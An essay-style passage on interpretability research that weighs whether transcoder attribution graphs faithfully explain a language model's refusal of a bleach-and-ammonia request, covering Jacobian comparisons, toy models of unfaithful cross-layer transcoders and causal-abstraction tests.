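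High agreement did not guarantee that the graphs had found important features. The researchers ablated the ten main features of each circuit in the original model, then compared the effect with that of ablating random features from the same layers. In the task with four commands, ablating the main features changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.26 more than ablating random ones. In the other two tasks, extracting a fact and answering from memory, the differences were 0.004 and 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The computation may have been spread over more than ten features, but 98.7% agreement would still be a poor reason to trust a graph of refusal from the same replacement model.

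### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked which transcoder features correspond to something in the original MLP layer. They examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found many *neuron features*, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. In the Gemma 3 models, these accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations two-thirds of the way through the network, but were much less common in early layers.

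To test how faithfully the features describe a layer, the researchers compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that contains the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A layer's Jacobian describes how the layer responds to any sufficiently small perturbation. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, with each matrix treated as one long vector, was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers of the larger Gemma 3 models, sparsified neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders with the same number of active units.

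The value of 0.3 is compatible with the 0.8 from the 18-layer model. A Jacobian covers every direction of change, including many that the model may never use, and it leaves out whatever the residual stream carries past the MLP layer. The two studies also used different models and transcoders. But the lower value suggests that the agreement of 0.8 gives rather little information about the MLP layers themselves.

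Neuron features were also more stable across training runs. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for features that appeared in both. With a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 had a counterpart, and these accounted for 14% of activations. In most configurations, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features. An attribution graph drawn with a retrained transcoder could therefore contain quite different intermediate features, even for the same model and prompt.

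The other features may still be meaningful, since a feature for a concept spread over several neurons would not match any single one. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. A harmful-request feature could be a useful combination of this kind.

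It is uncertain how far these findings apply to Haiku's transcoder. The main comparisons used base models, not chat models, and transcoders with one dictionary per layer. In the only two cross-layer transcoders examined, both small, features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less closely, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model. They also measured faithfulness only for tiny changes, whereas the refusal experiments reversed whole groups of features.

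The results suggest two checks for the refusal cases. Researchers with access to Haiku could retrain its transcoder from different starting values and see whether similar harmful-request features connect the danger to the refusal. They could also look for neurons that match those features and perturb them directly, so that any effect on refusal would not depend on the transcoder.

### Graphs made of neurons

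Sparsified neurons could also replace transcoder features as the nodes of a graph. Unlike those features, they are part of the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski drew such a graph for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B to study signs of distress after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. One neuron responds to "apologize" and related words and promotes them. The graph shows that neurons can have interpretable roles in the behaviour of a finetuned chat model, though it did not concern refusal.

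Neuron graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token also had larger gaps, as measured by lower replacement scores, than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not than graphs made with some other transcoders. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features based on only their strongest activations. They were harder to interpret over the full range of activations, as we would expect if they respond to several subjects.

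Transcoder features and neurons differed most in how they responded to specific combinations of words. The researchers looked for units that respond to common two-word phrases such as "public health". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. This matters for refusal because the published graphs depend on narrow concepts such as making a bomb or mixing bleach with ammonia. A neuron graph might predict Haiku's responses more accurately but have no single node for the concept a researcher wants to test.

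## Why matching activations and passing tests can leave the mechanism open

A replacement model could reproduce every activation of the original exactly and still compute them differently, much as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. Ameisen and colleagues hope they have limited this problem by training on varied text and by making the CLT match the MLP output at every layer, not just the final prediction. They say neither step guarantees the same mechanism.

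### Memorizing an answer that the model computes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but the example is simple enough to check by hand.

The model that the transcoder imitates has one layer, which computes the absolute value of every number in its input. It uses two neurons for each number:

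$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Trained on these inputs, the transcoder learns almost exactly the original model's neurons.

Olah then made one input much more common than any other, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When it made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognizes this input and writes the whole answer at once:

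$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original model doesn't treat $p$ differently from other inputs, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model computes. The sparsity penalty favors this because a faithful transcoder needs three active features on $p$, one for each number, and the datapoint feature replaces all three. Whether such features formed depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

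Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and its output for the first three numbers is (1, 1, 1), which matches the original model exactly. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the original model returns (0.9, 1, 1). If no other feature is active, the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its output for each number depends on all three.

Haiku's transcoder might have learned a datapoint feature for the common warning against mixing bleach and ammonia, even if Haiku itself works out the danger from what it knows about the two products. But as Olah notes, large models very likely do memorize some text, and if Haiku memorized this warning, a feature for it would be faithful.

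### Matching derivatives

The two mechanisms agree on $p$ itself but differ in their Jacobians. For the first three numbers at $p$, these are

$$J_{\mathrm{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's training loss. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, so he compares how the two respond to a small change in a random direction $v$. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant $K$:

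$$\left\| J_{\mathrm{model}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, K \left\| J_{\mathrm{model}}\, v - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\, v \right\|^2$$

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the reconstruction error on $p$ is zero. Adding the penalty removed the datapoint feature from Olah's toy model, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

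A transcoder could artificially improve its Jacobian match by learning barely active features with large weights, which change its derivatives but contribute little to its output or to the sparsity penalty. A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help represent. A good description of the concept would leave out the nine weak responses. Some of the mismatch behind the low Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B could therefore be harmless, but Olah's argument doesn't establish how much.

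### How cross-layer training rewards skipped steps

Olah also points out that a transcoder has to produce the right activations after each step, which rules out many algorithms that differ from the original model's. A cross-layer transcoder loosens this restriction, because a single feature can write results that took the original model several layers to compute.

The CLT may match the original model's activations without matching its mechanism when it collapses the Copenhagen features into its first layer. In the per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues found that such features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over the following layers. But the evidence for this chain comes from another replacement model, so we can't tell which graph is right from the comparison alone.

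Lange and colleagues argue in the online version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of $N$. The tanh function in the penalty increases the advantage of using one feature. For a strongly active feature with $c \cdot a = 2$, the penalty for writing to two layers is $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99$, while the penalty for two such features that each write to one layer is $2\tanh(2) \approx 1.93$. If an early feature can predict the result of a later step, adding that result to its outputs barely increases the penalty.

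To test this where they knew the mechanism, they built a network with two MLP layers by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1) \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second layer combines these results into the answer:

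$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and the answer is 1. If only one pair differs, the answer is 0.

The CLT reproduced the activations perfectly for all 16 possible inputs. But when the sparsity pressure was strong enough, it never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the inputs with a positive answer and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. A separate transcoder for each layer did recover the second step.

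Many perturbation experiments would not have revealed the CLT's mistake. Consider a simplified feature that recognizes (1, −1, 1, −1) and writes $e = g = 1$ at the first layer and $i = 1$ at the second:

| Change | Answer in the original | Answer predicted by the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what the feature writes at both layers | 0 (forced by the patch) | 0 |
| Remove only what it writes at the first layer | 0 | 1 |

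Suppressing the feature lowers the answer whether or not the CLT represents the mechanism correctly, so that test alone can't reveal the mistake. The mistake appears when a researcher changes the first layer's output, leaves the feature's later output in place, and compares the result with the CLT's prediction. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which breaks the interaction between layers instead of removing a component.

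The evidence from real language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained together for comparison, did not show this imbalance. In CLT graphs of Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

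Lange and colleagues also compared two graphs of how Gemma-2-2B continues a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words related to selling, and a few connections appear specific to the licence. The CLT graph leads almost directly from early token features to the answer, as if the model had memorized the text. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering these features made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. This is good evidence that the CLT missed something that can affect the answer, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may have memorized this passage, in which case the per-layer graph would contain steps that the model doesn't use.

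In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a milder imbalance in a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training distribute them over the 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer only 0.90. They consider the early surplus consistent with the argument of Lange and colleagues. But the peak was 14.4 features in layer 16, so this CLT hadn't moved most of its active features to the early layers. Its graphs also had higher completeness and replacement scores than those of the alternatives, but these scores are weak evidence about skipped steps, because a shortcut made entirely of features counts as fully explained.

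One reader of the online version saw the licence example as a single feature that the CLT had missed. The authors replied that the loss function makes such omissions systematic. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy model numbers other than 1 and −1. The authors agreed that this would be a useful test, but said that correct predictions are not enough to make a description faithful, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input.

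The paper's preferred remedy is to penalize a feature's output at each layer separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The toy model may also exaggerate the problem, because a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for the huge variety of prompts a language model sees.

### A language model with known neurons

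Researchers can judge a transcoder on real text more easily if they already know which units the model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories for this purpose. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but activates at most eight per token, so every MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. Most of the neurons also respond to something a person can name.

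They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron's output vector $v_i$, they looked for the most similar vector $r_j$ in the dictionary and averaged the similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder still scored higher when the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity in training changed. This supports using transcoders instead of autoencoders to study computation, since learning to map a layer's input to its output seems to constrain the features more than learning to reconstruct the output from itself.

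The same result shows that a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the transcoder recovered the neurons accurately. The error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That average may combine neurons that the transcoder recovered almost exactly with others that it missed. It also doesn't account for when a feature is active, and it allows one feature to be the best match for several neurons.

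The task is harder for Haiku's transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained their transcoder with the right number of features and the right sparsity, but nobody knows the right values for Haiku, or whether they exist. They tested a transcoder for only one layer, so the experiment didn't test skipping steps between layers. They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on this dense layer and comparing its features with the sparse neurons would be closer to the situation in Haiku.

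### What would make a graph an explanation

Causal abstraction gives one precise definition of when an algorithm describes a network's mechanism. The algorithm has a few named variables, such as "this mixture is dangerous". It is a causal abstraction of the network if researchers can map parts of the network's activity to these variables so that changing the activity has the same effect in the network as changing the matching variable has in the algorithm.

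Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a base input $b$, but replace the activity $h$ that they have mapped to a variable $Z$ with the activity from another input $s$. Network $N$ and algorithm $A$ should then give the same answer:

$$N\big(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = A\big(b;\; Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big)$$

Suppose the base input asks for an advertisement for cleaning with vinegar and baking soda, and the source input $s$ asks for one about bleach and ammonia. If $h$ represents the danger, replacing its value in the base run with its value from $s$ should make the model refuse the harmless request. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after such a swap.

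The Dallas experiment comes close to an exchange of activations between prompts, because the "California" features came from a prompt about Oakland and the algorithm predicts "Sacramento". The ablations in the cleaning-products case reversed features, which may create states that no prompt produces. Exchanging activations between prompts at their natural strength would avoid most of this problem.

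But the definition doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with arbitrarily powerful maps, and under assumptions it describes as reasonable, any algorithm fits any network. One of its experiments reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a language task using randomly initialized models that could not do the task.

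A very flexible map from a model's activations to a "danger" variable can do the computation itself. After the model has read a request, its activations usually still encode which products the request named. The map could decode the names and compute whether the products are dangerous together, and the result would be treated as the model's own "danger" variable. The match would then be perfect even if the model never represents danger.

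Sutter and colleagues object to the obvious reply, which is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. They argue that this relies on an assumption about how models represent information, and that without that assumption there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Their proof doesn't make the Haiku experiments trivial, because each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes fixed vectors, and the transcoder learned these directions and vectors without any hypothesis about refusal. The remaining flexibility comes mainly from researchers, who choose a few groups of features out of 30 million and decide what to call them.

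Simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. Statisticians call this kind of problem non-identifiable, because even plentiful evidence can't single out one answer.

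Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related freedom in transcoders. They changed the training so that features that don't copy neurons became combinations of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction. Under ordinary training, the weights of those features stayed closer to their random starting values than the weights of features that do copy neurons. Reconstruction evidently leaves much of the dictionary undetermined. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits from models trained with few nonzero weights can also misrepresent those models' computations.

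Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it supports correct predictions and successful interventions. This seems right for many purposes, but it makes the choice of tests more important, because two accounts of refusal can agree on every published experiment and still give different predictions for another prompt.

Stricter tests can rule out some of the alternatives. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a transcoder's account is hard to relate to a network's parameters because the transcoder has a different mathematical form. They instead split the weights themselves into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For each input, only a few pieces should be necessary, and the output should stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed. Training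 includes combinations chosen adversarially to change the output as much as possible.

This criterion would expose the shortcut in the toy model of Lange and colleagues. In the CLT, the second layer contributes nothing of its own, but removing that layer's weights from the toy model stops it from producing the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied their method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is far from a test on a production model that refuses requests.

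### The replacement model as a model organism

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare replacement models to model organisms, such as the mice biologists study because they can't experiment freely on people. Researchers study a manageable substitute and draw conclusions about the original based on a similarity they seldom test. Šekrst and Geld say that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and object that this test can't distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

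Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by responses to perturbations, so that description is too narrow for Anthropic's work. But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because two different mechanisms can also respond alike to every perturbation anyone has tried.

A path from danger to refusal in an attribution graph is a finding about the replacement model, much as a pathway discovered in mice is a finding about mice. Mice and humans share many mechanisms because they inherited them from common ancestors. The replacement model also keeps the original's attention layers, but the CLT that replaces the MLP layers only learned to imitate their outputs, under a penalty that can favour shortcuts. There is therefore less reason than in biology to expect the same mechanism in those parts.

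The comparison fits the perturbation experiments less well, as Šekrst and Geld recognize. The features belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. If human patients recover after taking a drug developed from studies of mice, the drug works in humans, however different mice may be. Likewise, when researchers reverse the danger features and Haiku stops refusing, they have changed the behavior of Haiku itself.

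If an intervention changes the original model's reply, that doesn't show that the effect followed the path in the graph, just as a successful drug trial doesn't show that the drug works through the pathway found in mice. Šekrst and Geld argue that a misleading replacement model would tend to predict effects that fail to appear in the original. The toy model of Lange and colleagues shows that whether they fail to appear can depend on which intervention researchers choose.

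### Inferred danger or a memorized phrase

An invented version of the cleaning-products refusal shows how two mechanisms can agree on nearly everything researchers have tried. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be 1 when the words "bleach" and "ammonia" appear in the request, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 when the model represents the hazardous ingredient of each product. The model computes a danger signal $D$ in one of two ways and refuses if $D$ is above 0.5:

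$$D_{\mathrm{inferred}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2 - 1) \qquad D_{\mathrm{phrase}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)$$

Under the first formula, the model infers the danger from the ingredients, and under the other it recognizes a familiar pair of words. On the original request, all four inputs are 1 and $D$ is 1 under both formulas. Every activation is the same, because the model represents the ingredients even when it doesn't use them to detect the danger.

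| Test | Inferred danger | Memorized phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Advertisement for only one of the products | Answers | Answers |
| Original request, danger signal off | Answers | Answers |
| Original request, one ingredient signal off | Answers | Refuses |
| Same products, described by ingredients and not named | Refuses | Answers |
| Concert by two bands called Bleach and Ammonia | Answers | Refuses |

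The first three rows match what Lindsey and colleagues observed in Haiku and don't distinguish the mechanisms, but each of the other three would. Matching activations wouldn't distinguish them either if the transcoder were trained only on text in which the words and ingredients occur together, since it would reconstruct $D$ equally well from either. Jacobian matching could help even on the original request, because a tiny change in $c_1$ affects $D$ only if the model infers the danger.

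Haiku might also combine the two. If a share $m$ of the signal comes from the phrase, then

$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(m(w_1 + w_2) + (1-m)(c_1 + c_2) - 1\big)$$

Switching off $c_1$ on the original request leaves $D = m$, so in this simple model the remaining danger signal measures how much the phrase contributes to the refusal. This measurement is more informative than whether the model still refuses.

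The new prompts are easier to try on Haiku but harder to interpret. Haiku might answer the request that describes the ingredients because it didn't recognize the products, so researchers should first check that it can name them. A refusal would also be ambiguous if common warnings mention the ingredients. The concert prompt better isolates the effect of the words, and a refusal there would be strong evidence that Haiku reacts to the pair of words. An answer would be weaker evidence for inference, because Haiku may have memorized a warning that applies only when the text is about cleaning.

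In the published graph, the words for the two products feed the danger features, and the simplified diagram has no group for ingredients. Taken literally, this favours a memorized phrase over an inference from the ingredients, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could produce the same path for a model that infers the danger, either by skipping the ingredients or by learning a datapoint feature for the common warning. A per-layer transcoder might contain the ingredient features. If so, researchers could switch them off in Haiku, keep the features for the words active, and end the patch before the layers that compute the danger. Haiku's own neurons would then determine whether the danger signal and the refusal remain.
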